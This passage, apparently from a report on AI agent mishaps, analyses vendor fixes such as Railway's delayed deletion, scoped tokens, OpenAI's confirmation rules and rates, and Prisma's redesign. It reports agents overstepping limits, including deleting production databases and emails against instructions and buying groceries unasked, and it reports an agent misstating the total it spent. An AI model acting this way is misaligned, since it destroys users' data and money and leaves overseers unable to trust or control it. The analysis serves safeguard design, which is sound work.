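In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the deletion. The older API lacked the dashboard's 48-hour delay on deletions, and the token gave access to the whole account. The deletion cascaded to the volume's backups, which made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" of customers' data in case a data centre fails, even for customers who have not set up backups.

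The dashboard and the API had handled deletion differently for eight months. Railway introduced the waiting period in August 2025 for people who had moved too fast or selected the wrong environment (*Changelog #0252*, 2025). In *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, Abdelwahab blamed such accidents on people's tools rather than their lack of skill. By that standard the API was a bad tool, even though Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warned about permanent deletion.

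Two other customers had already lost data through the same gap, and neither mentioned an agent. *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the forum thread from eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, describes a database that wouldn't start because two volumes were attached at the same place. The customer meant to delete the spare volume through the API but deleted the production data instead. Around March, vitalife360dental reported in *ACCIDENTAL CLI DELETION* that they had deleted a whole production project with Railway's command-line tool, and support replied that this bypassed the trash and was permanent.

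Railway offered neither of them a recovery, even though it recovered PocketOS's data two weeks after antjanlaban's loss. Abdelwahab doesn't explain why. The technical circumstances may have been different, or a widely shared post may have led more engineers to look into the PocketOS case.

### Soft delete in the API

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the main fix on 1 May. A deletion through the API now goes roughly like this:

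1. A program sends the delete request with a valid token.
2. Railway accepts the request but schedules the deletion for 48 hours later.
3. It emails the account's owner a link for restoring the volume.
4. If the owner uses the link in time, the volume comes back. Otherwise the deletion becomes final.

Railway also delays deleting the backups, so they are no longer lost with the volume. The email matters because it reaches a person even if the agent doesn't report what it did. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so a restoration link would probably have reduced days of missing bookings to a short outage. It would have saved antjanlaban's data too. When another customer accidentally deleted a production volume on 5 May, the support bot could point to the emailed link, as Railway's *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026) records.

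Forty-eight hours is short, though. If an agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening, the deletion becomes final at six on Sunday. A small firm where nobody reads email at the weekend would not find out until Monday. A week's delay would require more storage from Railway but would cover most such cases.

Restoring a deleted volume can also be confusing. In the Railway forum thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a customer who accidentally deleted a development database describes attaching the volume to another service and still failing to get the data back.

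### Wiped volumes and emptied tables

Soft delete protects a volume that is deleted, but not one that is wiped, meaning that its contents are erased but the volume is kept. A week after the fix, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported in *Production Data Loss* having accidentally replaced a production volume, and was told that a deleted volume would be recoverable for 48 hours, but that there was "no path forward" if the customer had wiped it. In December 2026, Railway's *Backups* still warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, the same sentence Crane had complained about in April.

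A delay on volume deletions also doesn't cover deletions inside the database. In September 2026, pernorrgren reported in *Volume data loss* that every core table of a live app was empty while the volume was healthy. Railway's support bot replied that the company couldn't recover this kind of loss. An agent with the database password can empty a table without calling Railway's API. Replit's agent destroyed Lemkin's records with database commands, so the delay would not have helped him.

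According to its release notes, Railway added point-in-time recovery for Postgres databases in mid-May 2026. Owners can use it to restore emptied tables by returning a database to an earlier moment. But they have to switch it on, and pernorrgren had not configured any backups either. For the loss of a whole volume, Railway recommends logical dumps, which are complete exports of the data.

It is also unclear what, if anything, the new delay covers besides volumes. Abdelwahab wrote that "all deletes" now wait 48 hours, but the release note mentions only volumes. In 2025, the customer ebuka101 had read Railway's post about the grace period and expected it to apply to a deleted environment, but support said that deleting a whole environment was final.

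### What a token allows

The delay would have saved PocketOS's data, but the agent would still have held a token for the whole account. Railway's *Public API* listed these options in December 2026:

- An account token can do anything its owner can do, across every workspace the owner belongs to.
- A workspace token covers everything in one workspace. Railway advises treating it like an administrator's access.
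- A project token covers one environment of one project.
- An OAuth token covers what a user has approved for an outside application. OAuth is a standard for granting an application limited access without handing it a password.

Railway's project tokens can be limited by environment, although Crane claimed that its tokens could not. He was right that customers couldn't limit a token to certain operations. PocketOS wanted to manage domains, and Railway lists no token that can do only that.

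A project token for staging would have kept the agent away from the rest of the account, but it might not have saved the database. If staging and production shared the volume, as the agent's explanation suggests, Railway might have refused the request, or treated the volume as part of staging and allowed the deletion.

Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access, and he promised to revisit it. In late May, *Where Railway is, and where it's going (Summer 2026)* (Saraceno, 2026) listed scoped API tokens among planned improvements that customers had long wanted. In August, dimau asked in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* for a read-only token so that an agent could inspect production without changing it. The accepted answer was that Railway still had no such token. It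 suggested instructing the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, but written safety rules had not stopped the agent at PocketOS.

The December documentation explains the choice of token clearly, but users can still choose the wrong one. To limit a token to one workspace, they select that workspace from a menu. Selecting "No workspace" gives them an account token, the most powerful type, though someone in a hurry could easily read that label as the most restricted option.

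### Short-lived access for agents

Abdelwahab recommended connecting agents through Railway's remote MCP server instead of leaving tokens on disk. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent may reach. According to Railway's *Login & Tokens*, the resulting access token expires after an hour, so an agent that finds it in a file months later can't use it. The application can also receive a refresh token, which lasts a year and can be used to get new access tokens, so the protection depends on how well the application guards the refresh token.

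This system can offer something close to read-only access. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* lists a "viewer" level for workspaces and projects, but an application has to request it through OAuth. Users can't create a viewer token in the dashboard, as dimau wanted to do.

Railway (2026) introduced the OAuth login in January and the remote server on 17 April, a week before the PocketOS deletion, so the deletion prompted neither. By December, Railway had made its command-line tool the default way to connect coding agents, a route that De Arkland, in *State of Railway*, recommends and praises as "extremely low friction". The connection reuses the user's existing login on the computer without a second authentication, so the user presumably never chooses which projects the agent may reach. A developer in PocketOS's position has to pick the OAuth option to get narrower access.

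The MCP server also limits agents to a fixed set of tools, though Abdelwahab overstates the protection in concluding that this makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue". The hosted server has no tool for deleting a volume, but it has one for deleting a backup and another that passes requests to Railway's own agent. Before the PocketOS deletion, johanstivenrengifo reported in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that Railway's built-in agent, when asked to analyse a connection error, had deleted the database's volume and set up an empty one. The report is unconfirmed, and Abdelwahab writes that this agent's destructive operations wait for the user's review. Limiting the server's tools also doesn't stop an agent that has a shell and a token from calling the API directly, as the agent at PocketOS did.

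### What Railway shipped and what it promised

| Change | Status in December 2026 | Mistakes it would stop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft delete for volumes in the API | Shipped by 1 May 2026 for all customers | Permanent loss of a volume that any agent, script or person deletes, if someone notices within 48 hours | Wiped volumes, emptied tables and the outage before a restore |
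| Delayed deletion of backups | Shipped by the end of April 2026 | Loss of the backups when someone deletes the volume | Wiping a volume still deletes its backups |
| Point-in-time recovery for Postgres | Shipped in May 2026, but optional | Emptied tables and bad migrations | Databases whose owners never turned it on |
| Short-lived access to chosen projects | Available before the mishap, optional for coding agents | Use of an old token found in a file, and damage outside the chosen projects | Mistakes inside those projects |
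| Tokens limited to certain operations | Planned in May 2026, not in the documentation | Deletions, leaks and changes by an agent or a thief whose token doesn't permit them | Tasks that need a powerful token, and users who choose one anyway |
| Refusal of agents' destructive operations | Planned in May 2026, not in the documentation | Deletions that Railway can recognise as an agent's | An agent whose request looks like any script's |

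Railway has workspace policies called guardrails. The three described in Railway's *Guardrails* control public web addresses, public network connections and the sources from which members may deploy code, but none restricts deletion. They are available only to customers who commit to a certain level of spending, which probably excludes most businesses of PocketOS's size.

Of the measures that exist today, soft delete prevents the most losses, because it covers every customer by default, whoever sent the request. Tokens limited by operation would stop more kinds of harm. A token that can only manage domains can't delete a volume or read customers' passwords, whatever led the agent to try. In the hierarchy of hazard controls, that is close to elimination. But somebody has to choose the narrow token, and PocketOS hadn't realised it was storing a broad one. Narrow tokens would protect careless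 customers only if Railway made them the default.

None of these changes helps if the provider itself fails. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian investment fund, which kept its data only because it had a backup with another company. In May 2026, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account, which took Railway offline. Customers with a backup elsewhere could still access their data.

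### Who was at fault?

Crane accused Cursor and Railway of "systemic failures". According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), he blamed Railway's architecture more than the agent. He wanted providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as approval by text message, and to publish how quickly they can recover lost data. He also wanted them to enforce safety rules in the API and the token system, because a model may ignore its instructions.

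Many programmers on the forum Hacker News blamed Crane instead, because he had let an agent work where it could find a powerful token and had no recent backup outside Railway. He accepts no responsibility for either in his post. The criticism about the backup is fair, since an independent daily copy would have limited the loss to a day's bookings whatever had gone wrong at Railway. He is only partly to blame for the token, because PocketOS had created it for a harmless job and, by Crane's account, Railway gave no warning of what else the token could do.

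The user ad_hockey objected to the demand for confirmation: "It's an API. Where would you type DELETE to confirm?" Another user pointed out that companies couldn't automate any deletions if every destructive request needed a person's approval.

A dry run offers a way to confirm without a dialog box. A user called falcor84 described building one:

1. The program asks to delete something.
2. The API deletes nothing, but returns a list of what the request would affect and a one-time code.
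3. The program, or the person using it, checks the list.
4. A new request containing the code carries out the deletion. If the affected resources have changed in the meantime, the code no longer works.

Other users replied that an agent would just send the code back. One of them, andy81, argued that the solution had to be permissions, because agents "happily automate away intentional friction". This is probably right when an agent pushes past obstacles to finish a task. But the agent at PocketOS apparently mistook a production volume for a staging one, and a reply such as "this volume is attached to production" would have contradicted that mistake before the deletion. Railway's local MCP server now similarly shows a preview and then requires the agent to send `confirm: true`, which can correct a mistake but won't stop an agent that would go ahead with the deletion regardless.

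Amazon's cloud service has a stronger safeguard, which the Hacker News user easton described. Customers can turn on deletion protection for certain resources, and a program then has to turn it off in a separate request before it can delete them. An agent with full access could send both requests, but one whose credential doesn't let it turn off the protection can't delete the resources.

Delayed deletion needs no such preparation, and it allows for some wrong requests succeeding. It is the best general answer to ad_hockey's question because scripts keep working as before and a person gets two days to object. One commenter worried about providers keeping data that customers want erased for privacy reasons. A 48-hour delay seems a minor drawback for most customers, as long as the provider then erases the data.

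### Cursor and Anthropic

When Railway recovered the data, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion. Crane criticized Cursor, which advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop commands from damaging production. He also cited a Cursor employee who admitted in December 2025 that there was a critical bug in how Plan Mode enforced its limits.

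Of the vendors involved, only Railway publicly attributed a change to the PocketOS deletion. Cursor introduced Auto-review a few weeks after the deletion but didn't connect the two. Anthropic's rule against searching for other credentials was part of Claude Code's auto mode, so it didn't protect people using Anthropic's model through Cursor.

### Amazon's "user error"

Amazon, by contrast, called the December 2025 outage of its cloud service a "user error". Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, cites a Financial Times report that engineers had allowed the company's coding agent, Kiro, to make changes before the outage.

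The dispute resumed in March 2026, after a series of outages on Amazon's shopping website and app. According to CNBC and the Financial Times, an internal document originally listed changes made with generative AI as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that the reference had been removed before a meeting about the outages. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI wasn't the cause. It said its systems had allowed an engineering team's error "to have broader impact than it should have".

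That explanation is closer to Railway's than the phrase "user error" suggests. If one mistake can do more damage than it should, the company needs to limit that damage, whether an engineer or an agent made the mistake. Railway concluded the same about its API. The phrase may be accurate, but it draws attention to the person who approved the change and away from the access that person could give an agent.

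The natural remedy for user error is human review, in which a second engineer must approve a change before it reaches production. Review would stop some mistakes by both people and agents, and it could catch faulty changes that soft delete doesn't cover. But it is an administrative control, and heavy use of agents may weaken it. One Amazon engineer, speaking anonymously, told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". Review also covers only changes that go through the release process. The agent at PocketOS sent its request directly to Railway, so no colleague could have rejected it.

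## Confirmation requirements in browser and personal agents

Browser agents operate websites as a person would, and personal agents also work through the user's connected accounts. Both depend heavily on user confirmation because their vendors usually can't undo a payment or a sent email, whereas a hosting company can delay a deletion because it still holds the data. In OpenAI's products, the model usually determines when to request confirmation, so the user may see no prompt if the model misjudges an action.

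### What a click can do

A coding agent's harness can check a shell command against a list of permitted commands before running it. Operator, which OpenAI released as a preview in January 2025, worked from screenshots and acted through clicks and keystrokes. Such a list is of little use for these actions, because only the page shows whether a click enlarges a product photo or places an order.

The agent also works on pages that somebody else controls. A shop can move its order button or add a fee at the last step, and it rarely offers a test copy where an agent could practise. Some pages contain malicious instructions planted for the agent.

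Before adding safeguards, OpenAI tested the model on 100 requests of the kind it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight within minutes. The other five were potentially serious or hard to undo: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order. An agent that errs this often needs a check before it acts, even if none of these errors would have made the news.

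Agents that work through connected apps are somewhat easier to control, because the harness receives a named action such as "send email" instead of a click. Vendors can set rules by type of action. In its guide to app permissions, OpenAI lists the types that may need extra review, including messages, deletions, purchases, changes to sharing settings and disclosures of personal information.

### How the agent decides to ask

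OpenAI began by sorting actions according to how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. Buying shoes, for example, involves searching, opening the checkout page and placing the order, and only the last step commits the user to anything. The confirmation then works roughly like this:

1. OpenAI trains the model on examples of actions that do and don't need approval.
2. The harness adds written rules to the model's instructions. In the version of Operator's instructions that Willison, in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, quotes, the agent must ask before the final step of any task "with external side effects", but not before adding items to a cart.
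3. The agent works through the earlier steps on its own.
4. When it recognises a final step, it stops and describes what it is about to do. In one of OpenAI's examples, it has selected all the emails under a label and asks whether to delete them.
5. The user approves, corrects the agent or takes over the browser.

When the model in a browser or personal agent fails to recognise an action as consequential, the agent proceeds without asking the user to confirm. A coding agent, by contrast, normally prompts the user for permission before running a command that no rule covers.

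The user also sees the agent's own description of the action, which may be wrong. The prompt "Shall I save your medication reminder?" leaves out the date, so it would not help someone who assumes the date is right.

### The Operator grocery purchase

Operator bought a dozen eggs for Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, without being asked to. Fowler described the purchase in *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025), and the AI Incident Database dates it to 7 February 2025.

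Fowler had asked the agent to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He logged it in to grocery delivery services, which also let it use the credit cards saved there. The agent found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but that site required an order of at least $20. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. The agent switched to Instacart, and he walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app reported a purchase.

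The eggs cost $13.19. Delivery, service, priority and bag fees, plus a tip, brought the total to $31.43. The agent reported the purchase afterwards and gave the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout page obscured some of the fees.

A confirmation request protects better against an unwanted purchase than against one the agent has misread. If the agent had asked Fowler for approval, it might well have given him the same wrong total of $19.68. He would probably still have refused, since he only wanted a price, but a customer who did want eggs could have agreed and then been charged over 50% more than the agent had stated.

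OpenAI told the newspaper that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests this had happened before. Operator's system card had already reported that, on 607 test tasks that called for a confirmation, the agent asked for one in 92% of cases on average. At that rate, an agent that takes 25 consequential actions a week would take about two of them without asking.

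The company said it had begun introducing stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations where the agent should ask the user. The second measure fits this case well, because "Find the cheapest eggs I can have delivered" is a request for information that a model trained to complete shopping tasks could take for an order.

### Confirmation rates since the purchase

In May 2025, OpenAI replaced the model behind Operator with one based on its newer o3 model. The replacement had further training on when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse (OpenAI, 2025). On the same test, the confirmation rate rose from 92% to 94%, and the agent asked before every financial transaction. OpenAI linked its promise of stricter confirmations to the egg purchase, but its account of this update doesn't mention the purchase. The link between the purchase and the new model is therefore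 based on timing and how well the change fits the mishap, which is the middle grade of evidence.

In July 2025, OpenAI took the same approach with ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browsing with research tools and a terminal. By April 2026, OpenAI also had confirmation rules in the instructions for its general-purpose models.

| Date | Product or model | Asked when it should have | Asked before financial transactions |
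|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator, first version | 92% | Not stated |
| May 2025 | Operator, o3 version | 94% | 100% |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 100.0% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 94% | 100% |

The apparent drop in July is misleading because the test or its scoring had evidently changed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) also gives new scores for the two Operator models, 90.8% and 92.1%, both lower than before. OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test.

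A perfect score on financial transactions is encouraging but less conclusive than it looks. The original 607 tasks covered 20 categories, an average of about 30 tasks each. If the financial category was of average size, an agent that asked for confirmation in all 30 tasks could still have a true miss rate of almost 10%. The score also doesn't count unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%.

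OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains why the company puts the confirmation rules in the model's instructions and trains the model to follow them. If somebody finds a fault in the rules, OpenAI can change them quickly, without training a new model. Developers who build products on the model can also adjust when it asks for confirmation, so two products built on the same model may ask about different actions.

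A harder test in September 2026 gave much less reassuring results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated workplaces designed to provoke mistakes, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe solution. OpenAI ran each model with and without the confirmation rules that users get by default.

The written rules cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorized transactions from 38.0% of the relevant tests to 7.4%. The newer Astra model's rate fell only from 6.8% to 4.3%, because better training had already removed most of the problem. The rules did not reduce Astra's leaks of private data, which went from 4.3% to 4.5%, a difference too small to mean much.

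These percentages show that near-perfect scores on the confirmation tests don't carry over to situations where it is unclear what the user has authorized, as in Fowler's request. They are not estimates of how often the agents misspend money in ordinary use.

### Watched sessions, site permissions and refusals

Operator had a second safeguard, called watch mode, for sites such as Gmail where mistakes could have serious consequences. The harness paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page. ChatGPT agent kept watch mode and extended it, so that supervision was meant to continue for the rest of the task after the agent entered a sensitive site.

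Watch mode has an advantage over confirmations because it doesn't depend on the model's assessment of the action. But it can only detect that the user is present, not that they are paying attention. It also applies only to sites that OpenAI considers sensitive. Instacart apparently wasn't one of them, since Fowler had walked away when Operator bought the eggs, even though the saved card let the agent spend money there.

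OpenAI also had the agents refuse some tasks. Operator would not buy or sell stocks, and it declined banking transactions and similar high-risk tasks in 94% of tests. On a test of high-stakes financial tasks such as transfers between accounts, the newer ChatGPT agent refused 89%, while the o3 version of Operator had refused 98%. ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in a separate test, but confirmations don't fully make up for the lower refusal rate, because a refusal also protects users who would approve anything.

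Other vendors based more of their controls on which website the agent was using. When Anthropic began testing its Claude extension for the Chrome browser in August 2025, users granted or revoked access site by site. Claude also asked for confirmation before high-risk actions such as publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data, and Anthropic blocked entire categories of site, including financial services. In December 2025, Google set out a design for its own Chrome agent with checks before the agent visits sensitive sites such as banks, signs in with a saved password, completes a purchase or sends a message.

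Blocking a category of websites ranks highest of these measures in the hierarchy of hazard controls, because an agent that can't open a bank's website can't move money there, regardless of the model's output or the user's approval. It also can't help with a bank statement. Site permissions are weaker, because someone who lets an agent use their webmail to find a flight booking also gives it access to the page where it could delete every message. The agent therefore still needs to ask for confirmation before actions like deletion.

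When Fowler logged the agent in to Instacart, he gave it the use of a credit card, and he writes that he didn't think about that at the time. Google's check before sign-in would have come at that moment, when a prompt mentioning the saved card would have been useful.

When it released Astra, OpenAI let administrators of business accounts restrict the agent to approved websites and desktop applications. Few people will draw up such a list for their own use.

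### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers and direct through chat messages. In early 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, connected it to a real inbox. Yue wrote on X that the agent was supposed to suggest which emails to delete or archive and do nothing until told to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

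The real inbox was much larger. The conversation grew so long that the harness condensed the earlier part and lost the instruction to wait. The agent then started deleting emails. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. By then it had deleted more than 200.

Lemkin's code freeze had failed because nothing enforced it. Nothing enforced Yue's instruction either, and the agent eventually lost it. Careful testing didn't reveal the problem because the test inbox was too small to trigger the condensing. Trying an agent on unimportant data first is generally good advice, but it can miss problems like this when the test data is too small.

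A model can't follow an instruction it no longer receives, so training it to follow instructions more reliably would not have helped. The harness has to keep the restriction somewhere it won't be condensed. OpenAI's confirmation rules are in the system message, which a harness normally resends every round, so they should survive a long conversation. A restriction that the user types into the chat isn't automatically preserved in this way.

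Permission to read and label emails but not delete them would have been a stronger safeguard still. The agent could then have marked its suggestions in the inbox, which is all Yue wanted. A stop command that works from a phone would have limited the damage but not prevented it.

### Dots and ChatGPT Wallet

Personal agents became a mass product in the second half of 2026. OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September, and *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) presents them as a response to Meta's agent, Muse. OpenAI gives every Dot a separate computer in the cloud, with a web browser, and users can link it to over 4,000 apps. It keeps working when the user is away, which rules out anything like watch mode, where the agent stops as soon as the user leaves.

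When a Dot has no assigned task, OpenAI limits it to read-only tools, which it uses to look through the user's connected apps for ways to help, according to *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026). One early tester's Dot noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it and sent it after the tester approved. The agent can look for work without permission but needs approval before the work affects anyone else. Read-only tools prevent it from deleting email even if the model misjudges the situation, which a written rule can't guarantee.

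Dots also have their own confirmation rules, which the harness gives higher priority than Codex gives its equivalent. Testers who tried to hijack the agents initially found weaknesses in how Dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for approval. OpenAI changed the rules and repeated some of the tests. The new rules held in the scenarios it retested, including some in which the user had told the Dot never to ask permission.

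OpenAI tested what happens when the user's permission changes during a task, and Dots behaved correctly in 45 of 49 cases. They adapted in all 17 cases where somebody explicitly changed a permission. They did less well when they had to infer the limits across a series of tasks. Moderate oversteps, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. A reasonable user might not mind many of these oversteps, but an agent that works for months will do far more than ten tasks.

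OpenAI added a payment check that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced on 13 November that Dots could pay without seeing the user's card details and that every purchase would require a security check. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves with a fingerprint or face scan. The agent can't supply the scan itself, so the check still applies if the agent doesn't ask for confirmation. Whether the user can catch a misread price depends largely on whether the total on the screen comes from the shop or from the agent.

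This is the strongest answer so far to the kind of mistake Operator made, though OpenAI presents it as a way to build trust in payments by agents and doesn't connect it with the eggs. However, the Wallet controls only payments made through it, and Operator paid with a card that Fowler had saved at Instacart. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI extended the Wallet to US subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan, and Dots became able to sign in to websites with saved passwords. A Dot that signs in to a shop where the user has stored a card could presumably order there without the Wallet, and the user would again be relying on the model to recognise a purchase.

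### Mandatory confirmation or fewer prompts

Anthropic was removing confirmation prompts while OpenAI was adding a compulsory check for payments. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode, its form of automated review, would become the default in most Claude apps.

There is a good argument for automated review, since prompts cause approval fatigue and many users turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permission prompts or told the harness not to ask again about shell commands. An automated reviewer can also catch things a hurried person would miss. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. A user who only wanted the report uploaded might have approved this, but auto mode refused and asked the user what to do.

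The argument is weaker for purchases and messages. Spending $31 on eggs isn't dangerous. It was wrong only because Fowler hadn't asked for it, and automated reviewers are worst at judging consent. When OpenAI tested its own reviewer on invented Dots sessions, ambiguous authorization was also one of the weaker categories. Blocking is also the wrong response to many purchases. If it's unclear whether the user wants the eggs, the agent should ask rather than look for another way to buy them.

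Anthropic's evidence for auto mode also provides little information about browsing. The outside tests of prompt injection used a custom browser connection without the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own Chrome extensions.

The number of confirmation prompts matters more than whether they are compulsory. Suppose a personal agent takes 300 actions in a day. Most of them open pages or read messages, and four send something or spend money. Asking the user to approve all 300 would train them to click without looking. Approving only the four would take a minute, and the user would probably read those prompts. Automated review makes sense for the other 296, and as an additional check on the four.

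Vendors require confirmation for different actions. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent that asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. This rule is easy to understand, but it treats a draft calendar entry like a message to a customer, so a busy user will see many prompts. OpenAI's rules depend more on an action's consequences, so users see fewer prompts but rely more on the model. ChatGPT agent could sometimes continue when the user didn't answer a question, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, though it still needed the user's input to check out a shopping cart.

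OpenAI's agents now leave fewer actions to the user than Operator did. In January 2025, OpenAI trained Operator to hand over the browser whenever a site required a login or payment details. By December 2026, a Dot could sign in with a stored password and prepare a payment for the user to approve. OpenAI still requires that approval for every Wallet purchase, but expects to let users delegate more over time. A spending limit set by the user and enforced by the Wallet would be a cautious way to start, because it would cap the loss if the agent misunderstood a request.

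## Later mishaps as a test of the fixes

By early 2026, most of the protections described so far existed in at least one product. The mishaps that followed usually happened because the product lacked the relevant protection, the user had left it off, or it didn't cover the action that did the damage. They rarely happened because a protection failed to do what it was built for.

### Four reported incidents

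DataTalks.Club lost its database on the night of 26 February 2026. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by its founder Grigorev (alexeyondata), describes what happened. Terraform keeps a state file, a record of the cloud resources it manages, and `terraform destroy` deletes whatever the file lists. Grigorev had left that file on an old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began building duplicates. He stopped it and told Claude Code to remove them. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive of the old Terraform folder, and the agent unpacked it, replacing the new state file with the production one. `terraform destroy` then deleted the course platform instead of the duplicates, including a table of 1.9 million homework answers. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, restored the database 24 hours later from a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see.

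Grigorev's first-hand account is credible partly because he takes the blame. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he added that he had been skipping permission prompts and that the agent had advised him to keep the two projects apart. He rejected that advice to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He also saw the agent propose `terraform destroy` and thought it made sense, so he would probably have approved it if prompted.

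Chandler (2026) wrote in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that none of Grigorev's preventive measures involved changing Claude Code. Grigorev's own post contradicts this. Without waiting for a vendor to change anything, he stopped letting the agent execute Terraform commands or write files, and he now runs every destructive command himself. He also turned on deletion protection, moved the state file to shared storage and set up backups outside Terraform's control. A nightly job restores the latest backup and checks that it answers a query.

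In late July 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that an agent running Claude Opus 5 had emptied a personal website's live database in ten minutes. According to *What Happens When You Let an AI Touch Production* (2026), from the security company Secure.com, the developer had given the agent broad access and told it to run whatever commands it needed. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages an app's database structure. To plan a migration, older versions of Prisma wipe a scratch database, called a shadow database, and replay the project's earlier migrations in it. The agent gave Prisma the live database as the shadow database, so Prisma cleared all 22 tables and rebuilt the structure from outdated files. The evidence is the developer's own account and logs, though Prisma's maker treats the incident as real. The developer rebuilt the site.

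The 48,000 files disappeared in September 2026, also by one developer's account. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the project as software for analysing historical stock-options data. Antipov's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026) describes how the deletion happened. The developer asked Claude Code to refresh a mirror of the project, and the agent wrote a script to delete the old mirror, which contained 614 junctions. These are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted files there for 103 seconds. Its log listed 55,550 deletions, 7,332 from the mirror and 48,218 from the project itself. The script also damaged the local Git history, and the developer had no current copy elsewhere. Nobody has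 independently confirmed the loss, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* used the word "allegedly" in its headline.

The Swedish television case doesn't belong with the other three, because an agent probably wasn't involved. On 14 October 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed a newspaper report in which unnamed sources blamed an AI agent on the production company's server. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a technical breakdown at that point. A day later, Tom's Hardware ran the headline *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, although the article also reported TV4's conclusion that "the human factor" was responsible. Priestley reports that programme director Mia Lindqvist attributed the loss to a failed backup. The raw footage survived, so editors can recut the series, but the launch slipped from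 November to 2027. TV4 was investigating its own programme, but a named executive's finding is still stronger evidence than claims from anonymous sources. The case can't test any control on agents, but it shows why recovery measures shouldn't depend on who made the mistake, since a working backup would have saved the edit either way.

### Prisma removes the dangerous commands

Of the companies whose tools were involved in these later incidents, Prisma published the most thorough response. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) calls such deletions tool failures and cites the Replit and DataTalks.Club cases as well as the July one. When older versions of Prisma met a state they couldn't handle, they suggested a command that wipes the whole database, which people ran and agents later ran too.

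Warnings made little difference, partly because when one stopped an unattended command, the error message gave the agent the option that skips the warning. Madden links this to a case in which a request about one database field ended with 87 dropped tables, because the project's settings pointed to production and nothing in the tool checked for this.

Prisma first patched the commands that agents had misused. Version 6.5 stopped offering the reset, and when version 6.15 detects an agent, it refuses to run the most destructive commands until a person consents. Neither step seems to have covered the shadow database, which Prisma wiped without a prompt at the start of every run. A guard on commands meant to delete data can miss a planning command that deletes data as a side effect.

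Prisma 8 has no reset command or shadow database, because it plans a migration by comparing two versions of the app's database description without connecting to anything. Each database also has a marker recording its current version, and Prisma won't run a migration on a database that isn't at the expected starting version. An agent that uses the wrong address therefore usually gets an error. This counts as elimination in the hierarchy of hazard controls, at least for the July mistake.

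The redesign has limits, some of which Madden concedes. An agent that holds the database password can bypass Prisma and send delete commands directly. Prisma plans a service that would run migrations without giving the agent that password, but only for databases that Prisma hosts. Version 8 also lacks some features of version 7, so some existing apps will stay on version 7, which has the shadow database. The July incident can't have prompted the redesign, because Madden presented it within days of the incident and it had already existed under another name. Publicized deletions may have shaped the redesign, since Madden names several, but the July one mainly gave Prisma a chance to advertise it.

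### Recurrence at Replit and Cursor

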